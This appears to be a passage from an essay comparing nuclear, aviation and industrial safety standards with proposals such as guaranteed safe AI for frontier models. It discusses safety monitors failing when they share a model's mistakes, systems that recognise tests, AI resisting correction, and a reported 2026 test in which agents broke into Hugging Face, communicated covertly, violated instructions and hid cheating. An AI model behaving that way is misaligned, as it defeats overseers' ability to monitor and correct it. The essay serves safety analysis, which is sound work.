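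The risk to a neighbour is hard to calculate because it depends on the wind, the evacuation and where people live. For most decisions, the NRC instead uses two measures that are easier to estimate. Damage to the reactor core should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at this target would have core damage about once a century. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

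The goal for prompt deaths, 5 in 10 million, is one twentieth of the release target, 1 in 100,000. A plant that meets the release target therefore also meets the goal for prompt deaths, provided that a large early release would kill the average neighbour no more than one time in 20.

Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Regulators or companies would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which model capabilities would push risk above that level, and require stronger safeguards for models that have them. Companies can test capabilities more easily than they can estimate risk. Engineers can use physics to trace radioactive material from a damaged core to a neighbour's lungs, but whether a model's knowledge of biology leads to an attack depends on who wants to attack, what else they know and whether anyone stops them. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk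 estimates to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it.

### From a power cut to a damaged core

To estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged, engineers combine event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each later point where a safety measure may work or fail. A fault tree starts with one of those failures and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

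In an invented example, a reactor loses its outside power supply once in 20 years and has two backup diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. The fault tree for "no backup power" has two branches. In the first, both generators fail independently, which has a probability of 1/50 × 1/50 = 0.0004. In the second, something they share, such as contaminated fuel, stops them both, with an assumed probability of 0.001. Adding the branches gives a probability of about 0.0014 that the reactor has no backup power when it loses its outside supply.

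The event tree needs one more step. If the operators fail to restore power before the core overheats one time in ten, the frequency of core damage is

0.05 power cuts a year × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 7 in a million a year.

This one sequence uses up 7% of the NRC's target. If the containment building then fails early one time in 20, a large early release happens about 3.5 times in 10 million years. Engineers repeat the calculation for burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and other starting points, and add up the results.

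Someone who forgot about the shared fuel would estimate 2 in a million instead of 7. They would also overestimate the benefit of buying a third generator. It would reduce the probability of losing backup power by less than a third, because bad fuel would stop it too, but the incomplete tree would show a 50-fold reduction.

Something like this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Regulators had mostly set their goals for one reactor at a time, and Gordon and colleagues report that the disaster drew attention to accidents involving several reactors, or reactors and spent fuel pools, at once. Engineers now more often include earthquakes, floods and combinations of hazards in their trees, but they can still include only causes that somebody has thought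 of.

### Limits in some countries, guides in others

ONR, the British nuclear regulator where Gordon works, uses two figures for each kind of risk: a Basic Safety Level, which a new facility should at least meet, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which inspectors generally stop asking for further safety improvements. For the risk that an accident kills a particular person off site, the figures match the bounds of R2P2's tolerable region for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. For an accident that kills 100 people, they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. ONR uses both figures to guide its decisions, but the legal duty is still to keep risk ALARP.

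Other countries differ in how binding they make their numerical targets. Gordon and colleagues surveyed regulators and technical bodies and found that core damage targets for existing reactors differ by a factor of 100.

| Country | Core damage per reactor-year, existing reactors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 1 in 10,000 | Objective |
| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 | Limit |
| Switzerland | 1 in 10,000, with a stricter figure of 1 in 100,000 | Legal limit, with the stricter figure as an objective |
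| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | Objective (a limit for new reactors) |
| Netherlands | 1 in a million | Limit |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain | No figure from the regulator | None |

The gap between the Dutch and American targets doesn't mean that Dutch reactors are 100 times safer, because targets don't measure actual safety and countries count different things. France leaves malicious acts out of its figure for new reactors. Some regulators define a large release by a fixed quantity of radioactive caesium, and others by whether people would have to leave their homes for a long time.

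Using the figures as guides makes sense because, when a calculation is this uncertain, a plant that scores just under a limit may be no safer than one that scores just over it. A strict limit also tempts companies to produce low estimates, which Koessler and colleagues list among the arguments against relying on risk thresholds for AI. But a company can justify exceeding a guide more easily than exceeding a limit. Sweden leaves the most to companies, requiring operators to set and justify their own criteria. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, but Swedish operators are legally obliged to do this, and most of them have similar plants to compare.

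Countries also differ on how much risk a change to an operating plant may add. Hungary permits no change that increases risk. Switzerland allows an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in 10 million a year, if the plant's average stays below 1 in 100,000. An AI developer under either rule would have to compare the risk of each new model with that of the old one, possibly several times a year.

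### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in chemical plants and many other industries. An engineer estimates how often an accident would happen without protection and how often it could be tolerated. A safety function, such as using a sensor to keep one valve shut until another has closed, must reduce the accident rate to the tolerable level. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how rarely they must fail.

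| Level | Chance of failure each time a rarely used function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour of a function in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

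The middle column covers functions that a plant needs at most about once a year. In the plant with two valves, a jammed valve would cause an accident once in ten years without the sensor. If the owner can tolerate only one accident in 20,000 years, the sensor may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

Engineers can calculate the rates in the table for sensors, relays and other hardware that fails at random. For software, the level instead determines how strictly engineers must specify, write, test and document it. The standard recommends formal methods more strongly at higher levels, but engineers may use other techniques if they justify the choice.

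### Software without a failure rate

A manufacturer can test 1,000 valves and count how many jam, but software doesn't wear out or jam. The faulty controller in the two-valve plant opened both valves only when the operator pressed both buttons while the valves were shut, and it did so every time. How often it would fail depended entirely on the operator. A careful operator might never press both buttons together, while a new one might do it in the first week.

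To calculate a failure rate, engineers would need to know which inputs the software handles wrongly and how often each will occur. But if they knew which inputs those were, they would correct the software. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by the software testing tool vendor Rapita Systems, confirms that there is no agreed way to calculate the rate of failures caused by design errors.

The FAA counts a mistake in a design or program as an "error", not a "failure", although an error may cause a failure. When a manufacturer calculates that a flight computer will fail less than once in a billion hours, the figure therefore normally covers only the hardware. No one can test every possible state of a complex system, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. The manufacturer must do more of this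 work when an error would have worse consequences.

Canada is one partial exception. It requires the safety systems in its nuclear plants to fail less than once in 1,000 demands "from all causes", which leaves no obvious reason to exclude software.

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. It has five levels. Level A is for software whose errors could be catastrophic, and level E is for software that can't affect safety, which has no objectives to meet. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out what the other levels require. Even at level D, the developer must show that the software's requirements satisfy those of the aircraft system it belongs to. The finished program must meet the software requirements on the computer that will run it, and must cope with abnormal inputs. At level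 C and above, the developer must also check the software's structure and its more detailed requirements, and at levels A and B some of the checking must be independent.

Level A adds a particularly demanding test. For each decision in the program, the tests must show that every condition in it can change the outcome by itself. In the faulty two-valve controller, valve B opened if its button was down and valve A was not already open. Three tests are enough for this rule. In the first, the operator presses B's button while A is shut, and B opens. In the second, nobody presses the button, and in the third A is already open, so B stays shut both times. Three similar tests cover the rule for A. The program passes all six, and it will still open both valves when someone presses both buttons at once. The missing condition can't fail a test that only examines the conditions in the code. (DO-178C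 also requires tests based on the requirements, and a good one would catch this fault.)

A proof would also have caught it, and since 2011 developers have been able to use proofs as evidence under DO-333, a supplement that explains how formal methods can satisfy the objectives of DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon describe earlier research at the University of York and the defence company QinetiQ on whether a proof could be at least as convincing as the tests it replaced. The researchers gave their results to the committee that wrote the supplement. DO-333 is optional. In an earlier edition of its software guidance, the FAA told developers to apply a supplement when they used the technique it covers, and only together with DO-178C. A manufacturer can therefore certify level A software, on which everyone aboard depends, without formally proving anything about it.

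### Whether good process is evidence of reliability

Critics object that a developer can meet every objective in DO-178C without learning how often the software will fail. Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, wrote of the previous edition, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked" (*Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 2*). He added that this makes it difficult to predict what will happen when circumstances change.

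Holloway and Graydon found the same gap when they tried to write out the argument that DO-178C implies. They could list what a developer must show at each level, but in many places neither the standard nor its supporting documents explained why that was enough, so they could write little more than an assertion that it was. Like the proof about the two valves, DO-178C also depends on its starting requirements being right, and it relies on a separate safety process to ensure that.

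Defenders of the standards can reasonably reply that an invented failure rate for software would be worse than none, because engineers would multiply it by real ones. Process is also only part of the protection, since the FAA requires manufacturers to contain faults so that one malfunction doesn't spread. Above all, the approach has a long record. The FAA justifies keeping the Concorde figures by saying that the combination of fail-safe design, numbers and engineering judgement has continued to produce acceptable safety in service.

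The record is good evidence that aircraft software developed under DO-178C is reliable enough, but much weaker evidence that the process is the reason. The same companies also employ experienced engineers, reuse designs that have flown for years and change them slowly, and nobody has separated the effects of these practices from those of DO-178C. A developer who followed the same process for a very different kind of software could not assume that the software would be as reliable.

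Rushby prefers safety cases, in which the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. According to a report from SRI, such cases can fit a particular system more closely than general guidelines and adapt faster to new techniques. They would expose missing reasons like those Holloway and Graydon found. But someone still has to judge whether the reasons are good, and Rushby acknowledges that this judgment needs its own scientific basis.

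People who want frontier AI to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion limit are therefore asking for a figure that regulators don't require of aviation software. But AI developers would struggle to follow the process that regulators require instead. An engineer can trace each requirement for a conventional program to the lines of code that carry it out. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the ones that implement a given requirement.

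In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reported that nobody he knew who was working on the next edition of IEC 61508 could see how a deep neural network would meet the standard's software requirements. He also doubted that code written by a language model could comply, since the standard has more than 50 documentation requirements and nobody would believe a model's claim to have met them. The second objection is easier to overcome, because engineers could check the code and write the documents themselves, which they can't do for a deep neural network.

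According to Ladkin, many of his colleagues were instead drafting a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how to use "encapsulated" networks (roughly, networks inside a system whose other parts keep it safe). In the two-valve plant, a network could choose when to add each liquid to get the best yield, while a simple controller prevented both valves from being open at once. This works because the controller can detect the danger from the positions of the two valves. There is no comparably simple check for whether an answer about viruses will help a student or a terrorist.

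## The case for requiring proof

Regulators set numerical limits on how often a valve or a generator may fail, but for software they mostly check how the developers worked. People who want proof for powerful AI would rather have mathematical evidence that the system is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only proof can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect will eventually surpass the best human experts at hacking, persuasion and designing molecules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make a broader and more moderate case. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety for AI above some level of risk or capability, and they argue that tests alone can't provide one.

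### What testing leaves open

A test shows only how a system behaves on the inputs someone tried. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, evaluators tested ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Engineers can often accept untested cases because accidental inputs aren't chosen to cause failures. Suppose a program mishandles one input in ten billion. Customers who send it a million random inputs have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting the fault, but an attacker who finds the bad input can send it every time. Aviation's failure rates don't apply to such attacks because the FAA excludes sabotage from them. Tegmark and Omohundro expect powerful AI to search for such inputs, and a malicious system or user to exploit them. A system might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

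Tegmark and Omohundro try to strengthen this argument with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is correct for a closed machine with known rules, because checking every reachable state, as in the table for the two valves, would produce either a proof or a violation. But the proof may be far too long to write out, so a system with no known proof may still have no flaw. The theorem also can't establish whether the axioms describe the real machine.

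Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about trust is stronger. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and they cite a proof checker only 300 lines long. A regulator could let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, as long as people controlled the specification and the checker. The regulator would not have to understand the proof or believe anything the developer said. Dalrymple and colleagues add that rival countries could use such proofs to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, much as parties to nuclear treaties verify each other's activities.

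### A DNA synthesiser in three parts

Guaranteed safe AI has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A DNA synthesiser, which builds strands to order from a four-letter alphabet, can illustrate how they fit together. Laboratories use these machines to develop medicines, but somebody could also use one to make part of a dangerous virus. Suppose a biosafety board lists forbidden sequences, each 50 letters long, and an AI system that nobody fully trusts designs the strands and sends the orders.

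The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. Here it might include the assumptions that the machine adds exactly the letters its controller commands and that nothing else can operate the chemistry. Since no machine is perfectly reliable, the model also includes a chance of up to one in a million per order that at least one of these assumptions is false.

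The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Here, no strand may contain a listed sequence, and the board must also choose the maximum acceptable probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such limits by collective deliberation.

The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification whenever the world behaves as the model describes. The controller compares every 50-letter stretch of an order with the list, starting with letters 1 to 50, then 2 to 51, and refuses the order if it finds a match. The proof is by induction, as it was for the valves. If no stretch checked so far is on the list, and the next one isn't either, the same is still true when the controller moves on. The controller starts the chemistry only after the last stretch passes, so it never commands a forbidden strand.

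The proof rules out one source of failure completely, but the whole guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for combining the two. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 99% over 10,000 orders but only about 37% over a million. These figures are lower bounds, so the machine may do much better. The value of ε can't be derived from the proof, so engineers have to estimate it by testing the machine and studying its chemistry, just as they estimate how often a valve jams.

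The proof concerns only the controller, so it would still hold if developers replaced the AI that sends the orders, even every six months. This partly answers the objection that proofs are expensive because each one covers only one version of a system. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly expect developers to write specifications once and then verify new AI systems against them at much lower cost.

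The machine could still cause harm. If the board leaves a dangerous sequence off its list, the controller will accept that sequence, and a thief who bypasses the controller can make anything. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore add hardware that detects tampering and erases the cryptographic keys it needs. They also want a global standard under which powerful chips run only programs that come with a proof of compliance.

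Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much more ambitious synthesiser that would reject any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. Its world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. A computer can easily compare a sequence's letters with a list, but to apply this specification it would have to predict what a new molecule might do in a human body.

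### Proofs and probability bounds

Dalrymple and colleagues accept proof that a system will never cause harm, a proven upper limit on the probability that it will, or in some cases an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computing. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and automated attacks on the system are level 4. They consider the guarantees strong only from level 8, where a search method must show how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't yet covered.

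This is closer to engineering practice than the word "proof" suggests, because aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is also a bound on probability. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft and nuclear plants as examples of the rigour they want. But they would go further than the FAA, which doesn't require a failure rate for software. They would require a world model that covers every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and that is conservative where it can't be exact.

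One example used to argue for requiring proof supports a weaker requirement. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders achieved this with calculation and generous safety margins, without needing machine-checked proofs.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark makes a similar comparison when he says AGI should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, which test the drug on a sample of patients, so the comparison is a better argument for requiring numbers than for requiring proofs.

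In their stricter 2023 proposal, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only mathematical proof gives absolutely trustworthy information, and they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The world economy produces about $105 trillion a year. The British cost test can give figures of the size they suggest. Removing a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people would prevent 800,000 deaths on average, which at £2 million each is worth £1.6 trillion before applying any disproportion factor. But nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance or of how much proofs would reduce it.

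### Whether anyone can write the world model

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like the complete sets of rules that such proofs would need. Even with those rules, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial state, which are very hard to get. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose makers had a guarantee that its software would run correctly but no proof that it would land safely on Mars.

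Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is equally correct whether the true value is 20 or 45, and nobody has to measure the starting conditions exactly. She also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge.

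This is a good answer for temperatures, but a commenter on her post asks how anyone could construct such a bound for human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow a range of behaviour for each person, and the verifier could require safety across all of it. However, if that range includes everything people might do with a chatbot's answers, almost any useful answer will lead to harm in some case, so the verifier will reject nearly everything. If the range is narrower, somebody has to justify leaving the rest out, and that justification will not be a proof.

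Another comment on Ammann's post calls the claim that useful bounds are feasible "risible", and adds that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. The remark about monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can show when it isn't.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software testing tool with about a million users, argued that formal verification only moves the problem, because developers then have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, but a good safety case also states its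 assumptions, so this is only a weak argument for proof in particular.

Tegmark and Omohundro had written that an AI should not synthesise biochemical designs unless they were provably safe for humans, and that DNA synthesisers should not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds also objected to this, saying it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark meant something simpler, in which experts would approve a list of safe sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else.

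Engineers could plausibly prove this about the controller's software, since it only has to compare sequences with a list of approved ones. But a laboratory wanting to try a new protein would have to wait for approval, and the experts would judge the protein's safety in the ordinary way, without proof. A list of forbidden sequences would be less restrictive but would allow dangerous sequences that no one had identified yet.

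### Proving a smaller part of the system

Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is hopeless to reason formally about the weights of a modern neural network, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Even a small model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the mathematics, but the conclusions would not apply to the real program.

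Omohundro largely accepts this for today's language models. He would leave the network unproved and put a "gatekeeper" between it and the world, like the controller in the synthesiser. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks. They argue that the advantage of networks is in learning, and that once a network has found a good method, another AI could extract it and rewrite it as ordinary code that is easier to verify. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk, an automated tool turned a network's method for adding numbers into a Python program, which his team then proved works for all numbers.

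Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The example of addition does little to answer this doubt, because addition has a short, exact rule and nobody knows whether conversation has one. He also warns that limiting AI to harmless tools would be unstable. A user could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and connecting its answers to a robot.

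Dickson thinks guarantees about the physical world will be approximate and hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that a short period can be enough if a simple backup controller is ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that the advanced controller's next few steps will leave the system in a state the backup can recover from. A chemical plant could use this arrangement if the backup can always close the valves in time. It would be much less useful for a chatbot, because a backup can't retract working instructions for a weapon once the model has given them to somebody.

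The most promising uses of proof are therefore narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a fixed time. Both have short specifications and could make AI less dangerous even if nobody ever proved anything about a frontier model.

Such measures would not let a developer claim that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this specification would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts. A developer could instead measure something easier, such as whether an answer mentions a listed poison. But a capable system optimising for this measure could satisfy it and still do damage, for instance by describing the poison without naming it.

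### Impossibility results

Some writers think a proof of safety for AGI is impossible even in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a realistic AGI would stay close to its original goal. He also pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. These doubts about very complex systems are reasonable, but they don't prove that a safety proof is impossible.

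*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) offers a theorem based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them.

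Hasan represents a single action by an AI system as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy the output must obey. He proves that any fixed, sound proof system has a limit. For every n above that limit, there is no x for which the system can prove both that x obeys the policy and that x's complexity is greater than n.

To see why, suppose that the system could prove such a statement for some very large n. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the x that the proof was about. The program would need only the rules of the proof system and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write down if n is a million. For a large enough n, the program would be shorter than n bits. But then x would have a complexity below n, which contradicts the proved statement.

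Hasan's theorem doesn't support his conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant action whose complexity exceeds a given bound. The theorem rules out proving both that an action complies with the policy and that its complexity exceeds the bound. The claim about complexity is already unprovable by itself, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, but compliance may be easy to prove. The synthesiser's controller can compare a 10,000-letter order with its list however random the letters look, and a record of those comparisons proves compliance without anyone having to know the order's complexity.

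Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each action instead of relying on one complete verifier. But he defines verification as the existence of a valid proof within the system. If the verifier couldn't certify an action, the system would have no proof to attach, so his conclusion would also rule out his remedy.

A related limit, known to logicians since the 1930s, does matter. If programs can use unlimited memory, no sound proof system can prove every true statement that a particular program will never do a particular thing. On a real computer, which has finite memory, a proof exists but may be impossibly long. A regulator who required proofs would therefore have to reject some safe programs, but this limit wouldn't cause the regulator to approve a program that violated its specification. Developers could avoid many of these rejections by designing programs with verification in mind,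 as the synthesiser's designers did when they had the controller check each stretch in turn.

### Where the programme stands

Guaranteed safe AI is still a research programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government body where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, has funded projects on it through its Safeguarded AI programme. In early 2025 one defender of the approach conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, and pointed to projects funded by ARIA and others as the tests to watch. Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but doesn't claim that it is certain to succeed or would solve every AI risk.

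Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want it to develop alongside testing and research on how neural networks work internally. They count on AI to write most of the proofs, which would reduce the labour. Better theorem provers would help less with the world model and the specification, because someone would still have to show that the model was accurate and that the specification ruled out the right things.

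A regulator could reasonably require a proof for a synthesiser's controller, because the specification is a list and the program is short. Requiring a proof for everything a frontier model might do would, for now, amount to banning the model, which some people think would be the right result.

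## The case that neither standard permits frontier AI yet

People can oppose frontier AI without demanding proof that it is safe. Regulators accept aircraft and reactors without such proof, but only because those technologies meet conditions that frontier AI does not. No regulator publishes these conditions as a list, but the standards for aviation, nuclear power and industrial control depend on at least six of them.

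### What engineers can take for granted

Engineers usually understand how their equipment fails. They know that grit can jam a valve and that bad fuel can stop two generators, so they can draw a fault tree and estimate the probability of each branch. Nobody can draw a comparable tree for a language model, because nobody knows which of its weights will produce a dangerous answer.

The worst accident in aviation or nuclear power is also limited. An airliner crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, and investigators then work out what to change. A nuclear meltdown is far worse, but most of the world survives and can learn from it. The outcomes people fear from frontier AI include engineered pandemics and a permanent loss of control, and the harm from these has no obvious upper limit.

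A third condition is a stable design. Airlines fly one type of aircraft for decades, so each year of service adds to the evidence about it. Developers replace a frontier model every few months, and what they learned about the old model may not be true of the new one.

Safeguards must also fail independently. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one task in 100, and a monitor misses one dangerous action in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets past the monitor in one task in 10,000. But if the monitor is a copy of the model and misses half of the dangerous actions because it learned the same mistakes, this happens in one task in 200.

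AI systems can also look for ways around their safeguards, whereas a valve can't seek out the one jam in 100 that its sensor will miss. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a November essay in Breakthrough Journal, the agents communicated covertly, violated instructions and covered up their cheating. A safeguard's failure rate then depends partly on how well the system searches for gaps, so a safeguard that holds for one model may fail for a more capable one.

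Finally, a regulator must be able to refuse permission. The NRC can deny a reactor a licence, however much the owner has spent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave only a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but only after their release. Companies' own limits are a poor substitute for a regulator's. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased.

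No industry meets all six conditions perfectly. Aviation has no failure rate for software, but it has stable designs, limited losses and a regulator that can ground the fleet. A reactor's backup generators may share a fault, but the containment building can still hold the radioactive material. Engineers can often make up for one weak condition by relying on the others, but the case against frontier AI is that all six are weak at once.

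### Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the case for waiting

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who wrote *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody should build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, because nobody can guarantee control of it. One of his arguments is the paradox that a perfectly obedient AI, if ordered to disobey, will violate the order whatever it does. This shows that no system can obey every conceivable order, but an autopilot that ignored an order to disobey would be no less safe.

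His better argument is that a superintelligence would have to avoid a fatal mistake for as long as it ran, so even a small yearly risk would add up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 99.9%. Reaching that total within a century would take a constant risk of about 6.7% a year. At one in a million a year, the total over a century would be only about one in 10,000. His conclusion therefore requires a high yearly risk, and the lack of a safety guarantee doesn't show that the risk is high, since aircraft have no such guarantee either.

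In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers using current methods grow AI systems instead of designing them. Nobody chooses the goals that training produces, and nobody can read them from the weights. The system may end up wanting something its developers never intended, much as people evolved a taste for sugar and then invented sweeteners with no calories.

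Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence to building a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch, and to running a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction can grow faster than operators can respond. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction, so engineers could not learn from the first failure. They want governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Unlike Yampolskiy, they think better methods might eventually solve the problem.

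Their argument supports caution much better than it supports the near-certainty in their title. Even if training can produce unintended goals, a system may not become powerful enough to kill everyone in pursuit of them. But an engineer would not approve a design that is poorly understood and whose failure could be irreversible, even if the chance of disaster were far below Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 95%.

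Someone could also reject both arguments and still oppose deployment until there is a credible estimate of the risk. The FAA won't certify an aircraft if the manufacturer can't supply a safety analysis, and it doesn't have to show that the aircraft would crash. This objection would no longer apply if developers produced a credible estimate that was low enough.

*De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, an article by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to slow the most advanced systems so that society has time to prepare safeguards. It also quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety specialist, who complains that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She wants rigorous assessment of concrete dangers, such as AI in nuclear operations.

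### Estimates of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023, the 1,321 who answered its general question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a mean of 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean in the December 2024 survey was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about 10% of the researchers invited to that survey replied, and it probably underrepresents people at frontier companies. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave much lower figures, according to the Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

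| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Harvard event audience, published 2026 | Nearly the same question, assuming AI develops "unimpeded" | About 50% |
| Superforecasters, published 2023 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, published 2023 | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
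| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%. Among people who have worked at frontier laboratories, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Evan Hubinger of Anthropic at over 10% within a decade and Geoffrey Irving at about 50% with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

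These ranges matter because British regulators' upper limit, a 1-in-10,000 risk of death per year for a member of the public, falls inside them. Suppose an AI catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity. The experts' 10% estimate for rapid progress would then give each person a 1% chance of dying in one by 2100, or about 1.4 in 10,000 a year, which is above the limit. Their 2% estimate for slow progress would give about 0.3 in 10,000, which is below it. (This combines the risk from every developer, whereas a regulator would assess them separately, and it leaves open whether people should tolerate so many deaths at once.)

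The standard provides no way to decide which forecasters to believe, and discussion hasn't done much to resolve their disagreements. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a structured debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points, and the debate narrowed the gap by about one point. However, they gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years.

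Asking language models doesn't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked them AI Impacts' question word for word and, as its title indicates, got an answer of 10%. But the models learned from overlapping collections of text, including people's published estimates, so their answers are not independent evidence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that a government should not use these probabilities to justify costly restrictions. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to help estimate the risk of an asteroid impact. There is no comparable set of past events for AI extinction and no comparable theory of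 AI catastrophe, so the probabilities may be only guesses.

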